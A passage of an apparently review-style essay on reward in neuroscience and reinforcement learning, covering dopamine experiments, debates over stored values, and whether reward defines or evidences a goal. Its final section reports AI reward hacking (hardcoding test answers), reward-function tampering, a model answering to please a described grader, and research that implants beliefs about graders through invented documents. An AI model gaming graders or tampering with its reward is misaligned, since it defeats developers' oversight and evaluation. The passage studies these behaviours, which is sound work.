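The main reply, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), addresses this point about states. The researchers trained 30 mice on an odour that led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then received extra water between trials without warning, while others received the same extra water after a new odour. In both groups, the first odour still led to water 75% of the time, but half of all rewards now came without it.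 A mouse that learned only what fraction of rewards followed the first odour should have treated the two situations alike.

Mice that received unannounced water licked less in response to the first odour, while those that received announced water licked as much as before. The dopamine response to the odour fell substantially in the eight recorded mice given unannounced water, and less in the five given announced water.

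Prediction error can explain the drop. The burst at the odour reflects the odour's value minus the value of waiting. If the odour has a value of 0.7 and waiting has a value of 0, the error is about 0.7. If water may arrive at any moment, waiting might have a value of 0.3, and the error falls to about 0.4, even though the odour still predicts the same amount of water.

This explanation works only if the model correctly describes what the mouse believes while it waits. A model with no states for the waiting period predicted no change in either group, and one in which the mouse timed the whole interval perfectly predicted a drop in both. A neural network trained by temporal-difference learning developed states much like those in the researchers' best hand-built model, without anyone specifying them. That partly answers the complaint that theorists can choose whatever states they like. The commentary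 *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interpreted the experiment as reaffirming the prediction-error theory.

A similar experiment on rats had supported the opposite conclusion. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng, Jeong and colleagues (2024) paired two cues with two different foods and also gave one of the foods without its cue. Rats approached that food's cue less, and a model of causal learning fitted their dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did. Qian and colleagues reply that the standard model had the wrong states.

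### Experiments from 2026

Two experiments have since strengthened the case that animals learn by looking back from a reward to the events before it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Some mice had about 60 seconds between trials and others had 600.

| Time between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
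|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were spaced 30 to 600 seconds apart, mice learned in about the same total time however many rewards they received. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials at 60-second spacing and 3.6 trials at 600-second spacing. This pattern did not hold at one-hour spacing, where mice failed to learn within the predicted 1.3 trials.

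Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice that had 50. Extra tones between widely spaced trials did not slow learning. Mice that received chocolate milk between trials still learned about the sugar in 12 trials, far fewer than the 27 expected if the interval between rewards of any kind determined how fast they learned.

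ANCCR predicts this rule because it updates its record of causes only when a reward arrives, so when rewards are fewer, it has to learn more from each one to cover the same stretch of the past. The version of temporal-difference learning it was compared with fitted the behaviour much worse, scoring 445.5 against 347.2 for ANCCR, where lower is better. But when Burke and colleagues gave temporal-difference learning the same rule for its learning rate, its score improved to 352.7. It still needed more total time to learn when trials were far apart, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. The experiment is better evidence for the rule about learning rates than for any particular explanation of it.

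*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly the idea that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. When a cue stops leading to reward, animals stop responding to it but relearn quickly if the reward returns, so some memory must survive. If that memory is a record of what came before reward, presenting the cue without reward should leave it intact, and giving rewards without the cue should erase it.

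Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar. A second group also heard A without sugar, but mixed with trials on which B still led to sugar. After a period in which neither tone led to sugar, each tone again led to sugar half the time. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned A. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward on B trials, mice relearned A quickly, which suggests that dopamine at the reward had erased what they had learned about A.

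Some prediction-error models can explain the difference between the two groups by assuming that animals keep separate memories for separate situations. A third group is harder to explain this way. These mice heard A without sugar for five days before they had any sessions with B and sugar. By then they had stopped responding to A, and any separate memory should already have been protected, but they still relearned A slowly. An ordinary temporal-difference learner does not revise its estimate for A during sessions without A. Jeong and colleagues also found that a neural network of the kind Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

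Neither theory in its present form accounts for all the results. The announced water is a problem for ANCCR, and the slow relearning of an absent tone is a problem for temporal-difference learning. Under both theories, a dopamine burst is a poor measure of reward alone. The original ANCCR paper even includes a different kind of prediction error, about how often events occur. The theories differ mainly on what the brain stores and when it updates that information.

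### Does the brain store values?

In a separate dispute, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not usually assign a value to each option before choosing. By value they mean the worth of a single outcome on a scale common to all goods. They note that this corresponds to *R* in reinforcement learning, not *V*, so much of their case concerns what we have been calling reward.

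They point out that people can choose without such a scale. A thirsty person can pick an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and look at other features only if the rents are similar.

The neural evidence is also open to other interpretations. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond strongly to an option when the alternative is worse and weakly when the alternative is better, which looks more like a preference than a fixed worth. In another experiment, researchers could tell from activity in this area which of four amounts of juice a picture stood for. But the activity might have reflected which picture or outcome it was, without placing it on a scale of worth. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test, which they believed nobody had carried out. If neurons encode worth, two offers of 0.05 millilitres shown together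 should produce activity like that for a single offer of 0.10 millilitres.

Similar doubts apply to neurons that seem to encode the values of actions. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that slow drifts in a neuron's firing can look like slowly changing action values, and that neurons that encode a policy can be mistaken for neurons that encode values.

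Hayden and Niv suggest instead that the brain learns a policy directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up always choosing the third, with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves perfectly, but nobody could recover the number of drops from those strengths. They cite an experiment in which people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When the experimenters later mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones. That makes sense if they had learned which option to choose in each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

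### Learning a policy still takes value

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that an agent can act without values but cannot easily learn without them. Methods that adjust a policy directly are called policy-gradient methods. They rest on a theorem about how to change the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, to increase the expected return *J*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\bigr]$$

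The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. In effect, the agent tries an action and then makes it more likely in proportion to its value, $q_\pi(s,a)$. The simplest method, REINFORCE, estimates that value using the return that followed the action.

The agent cannot use the next reward instead. With the two levers from the first section, it would strengthen only the left press, which is rewarded immediately, even though the right press has the higher return.

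The mistake is easy to miss because many laboratory tasks are bandit problems, in which any reward for a choice comes immediately and the choice has no effect on later ones. In these tasks, an action's expected reward and its value are equal. An experimenter who uses only bandit problems cannot tell whether an animal's behavior or a neuron's activity depends on expected reward or on value.

Fox and Loewenstein describe the values in policy-gradient methods as volatile because the agent computes them from an episode, uses them to adjust its policy and then discards them. A temporal-difference learner keeps its values and computes its policy from them when it needs to act. REINFORCE doesn't need stored values, but it has to remember the whole episode, like any method that waits for full returns. Some policy-gradient methods avoid calculating values explicitly by keeping a fading record of recent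 states and actions, although one can still compute the values from that record.

The two papers could both be right, though their titles suggest a conflict. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain stores a lasting numerical value for each good. Fox and Loewenstein show that a learner whose rewards are delayed needs some estimate of return, at least temporarily. One of the models that Hayden and Niv favour has a critic, which learns the values of states and uses them to compute prediction errors, and a separate actor, which learns only a policy. An experimenter would not find action values in either part of such a brain.

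Fox and Loewenstein think it is more useful to ask whether standard value is the right quantity to look for. It exists only under certain assumptions, including a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, and the monkeys in the juice experiments violated both of these. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, adds that what matters to an animal may also show in how it divides up the possibilities it considers. An animal that never considers an option does not need to store a value for it, and a search for neurons that respond to the options on offer would not reveal this.

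## Does reward define the goal or give evidence of it?

Reinforcement learning represents goals through the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes in full. Under this hypothesis, we can think of anything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis leaves open how the number relates to the goal.

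On one reading, the reward function is the goal, whatever its designer intended. If a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, its goal is to put rubbish in bins, even if the designer wanted a clean floor and the robot keeps emptying the bin to fill it again. In line with this reading, *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) describes reward as the intrinsic desirability of a state. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define desire in a similar way. On their view, discussed in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

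On the other view, reward is a signal about something else, as a thermometer reading is about temperature. The agent's goal is what the reward signals, and the signal can be wrong. In an online comment, paul_dfr called the two views constitutive and evidential.

### The same numbers under both readings

Suppose an agent's reward signal responds to sugar, but what is good for the agent is healthy eating.

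| Food | Sugar signal | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 1 | 1 |
| Unripe fruit | 0 | 0 |
| Cake | 3 | −1 |

As long as the agent finds only fruit, it learns that ripe fruit is worth 1 and unripe fruit is worth 0. We can say that its goal is sugar, or that its goal is healthy food, which it recognises by sweetness. The rewards, prediction errors and choices are the same either way.

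When cake appears, an ordinary learner comes to value it at 3 and chooses it every time. On the constitutive reading, the agent is doing better than ever, while on the evidential reading it is making a mistake that lowers its health by 2 units at every meal. We cannot tell from the numbers which reading is right. The two readings lead to different behaviour only if the agent can act on the idea that its reward signal is wrong. For example, it might lower its estimate of cake after reading about nutrition, even though every cake it has eaten was sweet.

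### Two jobs for one number

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that theorists give reward two roles in people. It has to be a signal people learn from, which requires it to be simple enough to be innate, and it also has to be what they ultimately try to get. He considers two candidates for filling both roles and rejects them.

The first candidate is the innate signal that food, sex or injury sets off. Animals can learn from this signal, but it makes a poor goal. If it were the goal, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways to get more of it, a familiar objection to the theory that people ultimately want only pleasure. The ideal life, on this view, would be wireheading, or stimulating the signal directly, as rats did when they pressed a lever to send electric current into their brains. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard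 similar behaviour, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological, and that they can resist it on reflection.

The wireheading objection applies only to some constitutive views. Suppose a button produces a signal of 10 but no food. An agent whose goal is to receive high numbers should press it all day. If the goal is instead what the reward function normally scores, such as sugar in the mouth, an agent that understands the button will leave it alone because it expects no sugar. People's resistance to wireheading is therefore evidence against the signal being the goal, but it is compatible with an innate list of rewarding things. Resisting the button also requires some understanding of it. A temporal-difference learner that presses it once will use the 10 to update its value estimates, as it would with any other reward.

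De Font-Reaulx's other candidate is satisfying goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. These are plausible targets, but we would need to explain where they come from. If people learn their goals, they need some standard to learn them by, and a terminal goal was supposed to be that standard. These goals are also far more sophisticated than the simple signals that teach an animal to eat.

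### Reward as progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, defend a goal-based view. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good the taste of an apple is. Their solution builds on the homeostatic model of Keramati and Gutkin, in which reward is the reduction of a bodily deficit. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that progress towards these setpoints is rewarding in the same way.

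The distance from the setpoints combines several needs, so the reward for meeting one need depends on the others. Suppose an agent is 2 units short of food and 2 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from the setpoints is √8, or about 2.83. Two units of food would reduce the distance to 2, for a reward of 0.83. One unit of each would reduce the distance to 1.41, for a reward of 1.41, so the agent should prefer the mixture.

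On this view, a student can choose a career without searching all her possible futures for the most rewarding one. Once she decides to become a lawyer, studying becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. Juechems and Summerfield also cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful.

In one experiment, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment is weak evidence that people seek balance when nobody pays them for it.

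*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* reports four studies in which people chose either the best or the worst item from a set. How fast they chose depended on how well the items fitted the instruction, not on how rewarding the items were. Activity in the brain's value network also tracked how much better the chosen item fitted the instruction than the other items did, rather than how much more rewarding it was. An experimenter who always asks for the best item could therefore mistake a signal of fit for a signal of reward.

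These goals came from the experimenter, and people may follow instructions for the sake of something else. Francesco Rigoli notes in *On the origin of the reward function* that a participant in a laboratory task may not care about succeeding and only want to avoid boredom or be admired by the experimenter. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as taking an extra bite of dessert when full.

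### Where acquired goals could come from

Rigoli proposes two ways for a neutral outcome to become an end in itself. A person may adopt an end that someone else pursues, or the outcome may repeatedly precede something rewarding. Rigoli bases the second on a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, who taught rats that a cue preceded sugar water and then gave them an aversion to the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that they wanted the cue for its own sake.

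A stored value would have the same effect, because the later illness would not correct it. As with saccharin, experimenters could separate the two explanations by letting rats produce the cue many times without sugar water and checking whether its effect fades.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, considers an agent that chooses its own goals and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its chosen goal state. Such an agent might make its life perfect by declaring every state a goal. Gershman's solution is to score each goal *g* by the discounted sum of prediction errors that the agent can expect while pursuing it. If the agent's estimates stay fixed during the calculation, most of the terms cancel, as they do in the shaping theorem:

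$$U_g(s) = v_g(s) - V_g(s)$$

The score $U_g(s)$ is the true value of the current state $s$ under goal $g$ minus the agent's estimate. A maze that the agent has mastered and values correctly scores 0. A new maze with a true value of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.1 scores 0.7, so the agent moves on to the new one. If the agent declared everything rewarding, its estimates would come to match the true values and the score would fall to 0. Learning slowly would keep the errors large, but Gershman also gives some weight to value itself, which slow learning would reduce.

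This explains how an agent could acquire new goals without already having a goal for each of them. The agent still needs a standard for choosing among them. Here the designer supplies a preference for pleasant surprises, so the regress that de Font-Reaulx describes ends at a standard the agent did not learn.

### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx distinguishes innate reward signals, which drive learning, from the target of that learning, a hidden quantity that he calls basic value. He compares this to vision, where light on the retina helps the brain represent how far away an object is.

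In his formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of moving from state *s* to state $s'$ by action *a*. The agent never observes θ directly. At each step it receives an observation *o*, such as a sweet taste, and revises its belief *b* about θ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},\theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

The agent updates the probability of each possible θ according to how likely the observation would be if that θ were true. For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a new food is good for it. If good foods taste sweet 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, a sweet taste raises the chance to 90%. But if the agent knows that someone has coated the food in sweetener, it expects a sweet taste either way, and the chance stays at 50%.

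De Font-Reaulx applies the same reasoning to wireheading. An agent that stimulates its own reward signal knows that the signal would occur whatever the basic value was, so the signal gives it no evidence about that value. He concludes that a rational agent of this kind, including an artificial one, would not wirehead, since wireheading would produce misleading evidence about its own target.

An agent can also learn basic value without Bayes' rule, by using the observation in place of reward in ordinary temporal-difference learning. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, the usual convergence proof still applies as long as the signal is right on average:

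$$\mathbb{E}[o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true value of the hidden parameter. Random noise does no lasting harm. If ripe fruit has a basic value of 1 and its signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the errors cancel out over many meals.

Cake violates the condition because its signal averages 3 but its basic value is −1. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar example, with healthy eating as the target and sugar as the signal. The agent's estimates still converge, but to the value of sugar. More experience makes them more precise without making them more accurate.

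The condition is sufficient for correct estimates, but an agent can choose well without meeting it. By the shaping theorem, a bias equal to a discounted difference in potential would not change the best action. The bias towards cake is harmful because it changes the ranking of foods.

The simpler method also loses the protection against wireheading. A temporal-difference learner updates on the signal from a button exactly as it does on the signal from fruit, whether we take reward to define the goal or to give evidence of it. To discount a false signal, an agent needs a roughly correct model of how its signals arise. De Font-Reaulx's Bayesian version also converges on the truth only if its model is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading.

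### Hidden rewards in engineering

De Font-Reaulx cites two earlier models from AI research in which the agent cannot directly observe the true reward. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and a robot share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour while helping them. For example, if the person starts making tea, the robot can infer that the reward is high when the person gets tea, and put the kettle on without learning to seek tea for itself.

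The other model keeps the usual reward channel but allows it to give false readings. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes, which a sensory error or software bug can raise or lower. An agent may then prefer a state where a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward but the true reward is small. They found that traditional methods do poorly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when the agent tries to compensate for possible corruption.

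They also studied two remedies. One is to give the agent richer data about the true reward, which can sometimes completely remove the effect of systematic sensory errors. An agent with a sweet tooth, for instance, might need a blood test or a doctor's advice, because eating more cake would only repeat the error. The other is to make the agent's choices partly random, so that it pursues the observed reward less strongly. This helps somewhat under certain assumptions, which fits Marklund and colleagues' finding that maximising a faulty proxy can be much worse than acting at random.

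*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent that has no reward channel. The agent can estimate its reward only by running an experiment, which may have drawbacks, so it has to decide when an experiment is worthwhile.

### What fixes the hidden quantity

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's reward function is hidden, and in the corrupted-reward model, the researcher specifies the true reward. A person's own basic value has no such outside source. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy.

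This avoids committing to objective values, but it makes mistakes harder to define. Choosing cake is a mistake only if the agent's basic value is health. If sweetness actually motivates the agent, then by this definition sweetness may be its basic value, and the agent would be right to choose cake. To call the choice a mistake, we need evidence that the agent represents health as its target, not just that health would be good for it.

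In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell also treat reward signals as evidence about a person's values, and they propose a more definite test. They argue that a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes many of the person's reward signals. They compare values to a strange object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Viewers can discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will still be there later, and the most compact way to describe the images is as views of one object. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television screen that turns half blue. Viewers would blame the television, because screens often fail that way, and people can similarly blame the drug for the rush.

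Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim. If no consistent valuation compactly describes a person's reward signals, a sceptic would be right to say there is nothing for the signals to be evidence of.

Their test can also favour the constitutive reading. In the food example, "sugar is good" is a shorter description of the signals than "health is good, but the signal is wrong about cake", so by this test the hidden quantity is sugar. In the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the authors say that by human values they mean the values embedded in the reward stream, not whatever evolution "intended".

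More signals could change the answer. If the agent also felt ill after too much cake and energetic after vegetables, "health is good" might describe all of its signals best. In the comments, a reader similarly suggested that rats short of salt always value a stable body, even though their response to salt reverses. The authors replied that if this describes the rewards best, it is what the rats value.

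Behaviour alone cannot refute the evidential view in its most general form, because a theorist can find a hidden quantity and a pattern of errors that fit any set of choices. The standard model is the special case in which the reward signal is always accurate, so the evidential model can never fit worse than the standard model. The evidential view becomes testable only when the theorist says in advance what the hidden quantity is or how the agent thinks its signals arise.

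De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less, without receiving any new reward signal. This shows that people do more than update stored values from reward. But someone who pursued only innate rewards and planned ahead could react the same way, by predicting later discomfort or other people's disapproval.

A better test would show people that a signal is misleading without changing how much of it they expect to receive. For example, experimenters could give people two drinks that they find equally pleasant, then say that a harmless additive in one of them stimulates the brain's reward system directly and will continue to do so. People who pursue the signal would have no reason to change their preference, while people who treat it as evidence should value that drink less. A control group could hear about an additive with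 no such effect, in case people dislike additives in general. If knowing the source made no difference, evidentialists could still compare the pleasure to an optical illusion that persists after we understand it, but they would need to say beforehand when people can correct for such illusions.

### Goals that no reward function can express

Both readings assume that a single number per step can represent the agent's goal. Michael Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a set of preferences and proved in 2023 that a reward function can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Hamidi and Deacon list these as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference.

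Abel and colleagues object to treating these axioms as harmless. Completeness requires the agent, for every pair of outcomes, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice can't be compared in this way, so anyone who writes a reward function covering both is rejecting that view.

The independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Let *u* be the value they place on each prize, with *u* = 0 for winning nothing. If both choices maximised average *u*, the first would imply that 0.11 × *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million) and the second would imply the opposite,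 so no values of *u* fit both choices.

Some simple goals cannot be expressed by any reward function that depends only on the latest experience. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate a 2021 theorem to this effect about goals that only divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to use the same colour in both rooms but does not care which. The return is the sum of the rewards from the two rooms, so the returns for red–red and blue–blue add up to the same total as those for red–blue and blue–red. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by including the last colour pressed in the state and rewarding a match.

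Abel and Ho conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they express, and different reward functions can express the same preferences. One example they cite is potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards but not which policies are best. If the reward function were literally the goal, adding a shaping bonus would give the agent a new goal even though the best policies stayed the same. A defender of the constitutive reading would do better to define the goal as the ranking of policies that the rewards produce.

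Other critics go further. Hamidi and Deacon accept the theorem but argue that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not designed to describe. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function because maximising reward destroys interpretability and restricts the possible solutions.

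Aronowitz argues that what a person values depends partly on how they divide up the possibilities, and not only on reward. In an imaginary example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her conscious thoughts and feelings are now secular, but she still separates Shabbat from the rest of the week and asks herself at lunch whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asks "meat or dairy?" may choose a different meal from someone who asks "spicy or non-spicy?", even if both enjoy the same foods.

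Aronowitz argues that Masha's categories are part of her valuing and not just a trace of her former values, because they still guide her choices and cannot be worked out from what she now finds rewarding. The supporting experiments are indirect. In one, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers tended to press it when a moving object changed direction, and German speakers did not, which matches how the two languages describe motion. This suggests that such divisions can come from something other than present rewards, but Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values continue to shape them. If they do, Masha could correct every misleading reward signal and still plan her lunch using a rule she no longer believes in.

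## Tests of whether trained AI models pursue reward

Both readings of reward tie it closely to the agent's goal, but reward could also produce an agent that pursues something else. This matters to AI companies, which train language models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model. Its score is a proxy for what the company wants, and a model that has learned to pursue the score may behave well only while it expects good behaviour to score well.

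### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally does not produce agents that want reward, contrary to what many researchers who worried about advanced AI used to assume. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts habits of thought into an agent. For example, when someone goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys the first bite, the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

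We can see this in the change that REINFORCE makes to the policy's numbers θ after each action:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t|S_t)$$

The return $G_t$ affects how much the network's parameters change, even if the network neither receives the return as an input nor predicts it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a famous example, reported by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, of an agent that learned the wrong goal. The agent received a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

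A toy version shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent weighs two considerations, "this way is right" and "this way is the coin". Let $x_i$ be 1 if consideration *i* favours going right, −1 if it favours going left, and 0 if the agent does not represent it at all. The probability of going right is $\sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, where σ is the logistic function and both weights start at 0. When going right brings a return of 1, REINFORCE changes each weight by

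$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{right})\bigr)\,x_i$$

With the coin on the right, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1, so the weights grow together. If α is 1, both weights are 0.5 after one rewarded step and 0.77 after two. If someone then moves the coin to the left, the two considerations cancel out and the agent is equally likely to go either way. In a real network, one consideration may be easier to learn and so have more influence than the other.

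"This will be rewarded" could be a third consideration. An agent that knows only a video game probably has no such concept, so $x_3$ is 0 and the weight on it never changes.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He imagines a person pressing a reward button to train an AI to put rubbish in a bin. Later the AI learns what the button does. Its training strengthened thoughts about rubbish, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

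Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the coin or running right. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care only about that. Similarly, in the hungry-thirsty grid, selection for eating favoured agents that were also rewarded for drinking.

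### Agents that plan

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan ahead. Some agents are designed to pursue reward. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward signal, but he doubts that any real training method comes close to AIXI.

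Theorems also show that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner objects that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent trained with these methods would eventually go there and take it. But people can avoid addiction by not trying the drug.

Critics reply that the AI systems people worry about most will plan. On one version of this view, people do pursue reward but are bad at it. For example, they say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfect life, perhaps because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs everything else. A more capable planner would add up its future rewards more accurately, so it should come closer to maximising them.

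In *Reward Function Design*, Steve Byrnes explains that a planner usually judges its plans using learned values instead of the reward function. Training brings these values close to the reward function's output in familiar situations, but they can be wrong in new ones. The reward function corrects them only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the agent has copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its reward function.

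Suppose a side door in the corridor leads to a switch that sets off a reward signal of 10. A rat that has never opened the door may give that route a value of 0 and continue to the pellet. A planner that could run its reward function on imagined outcomes would go to the switch. Both agents plan, but only the second pursues the reward function's output in a situation it has never experienced.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their reward function would score the drug highly. Some people take medicines that block a drug's rewarding effects. The example is ambiguous, though, because addiction also brings years of misery, so someone who refuses the drug may be correctly predicting their long-run return.

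### Reward hacking without reward-seeking

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December 2025 he answered that "reward hacking" can mean either finding an unintended solution to the task as specified or trying to maximise the reward signal itself. He said that almost everything researchers had observed was the first kind, while his essay had been about the second.

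As evidence, Turner cited a 2024 Anthropic study in which Carson Denison and colleagues tried to lead a model gradually into editing its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that the model had little tendency to tamper with its reward. It is weaker evidence about whether the model pursued reward in ordinary ways, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had good experimental data on that. Different motives can produce the same behaviour, and even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may not have reward as its main aim.

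Turner also said that he now finds direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking would need to take hold early in training, before an agent knows what reward is. But a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. In the toy example, $x_3$ would be 1 from the start, and its weight would grow like the others. That weight could overtake the others, because "this will be rewarded" applies to every task and not just to those where the agent should "go right". Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser unless someone sets out to make one.

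### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published an experiment on the kind of motive Turner had described as untested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be part of training, a test or a system that monitors the model in use. This definition is broader than Turner's, since a model can seek reward in this sense without preferring reward to finishing the task.

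If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Researchers therefore change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes. Outcome devaluation tests animals in a similar way, by making a food less appealing and checking whether the animal still acts to get it.

The easiest way to test for reward-seeking is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. These prompts can reveal reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues found that they measure it poorly, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test and give the answer the testers seem to want.

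Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if a false claim were true. The documents described only someone's preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, because the model might then have copied the AI. Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.

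Teaching a model only that the grader rewards comprehensions would not be enough, because if it then wrote more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and saw it in early experiments. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions.

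They therefore set the grader against another authority with the opposite preference, and trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped. With the developer as the other authority, the possible results are:

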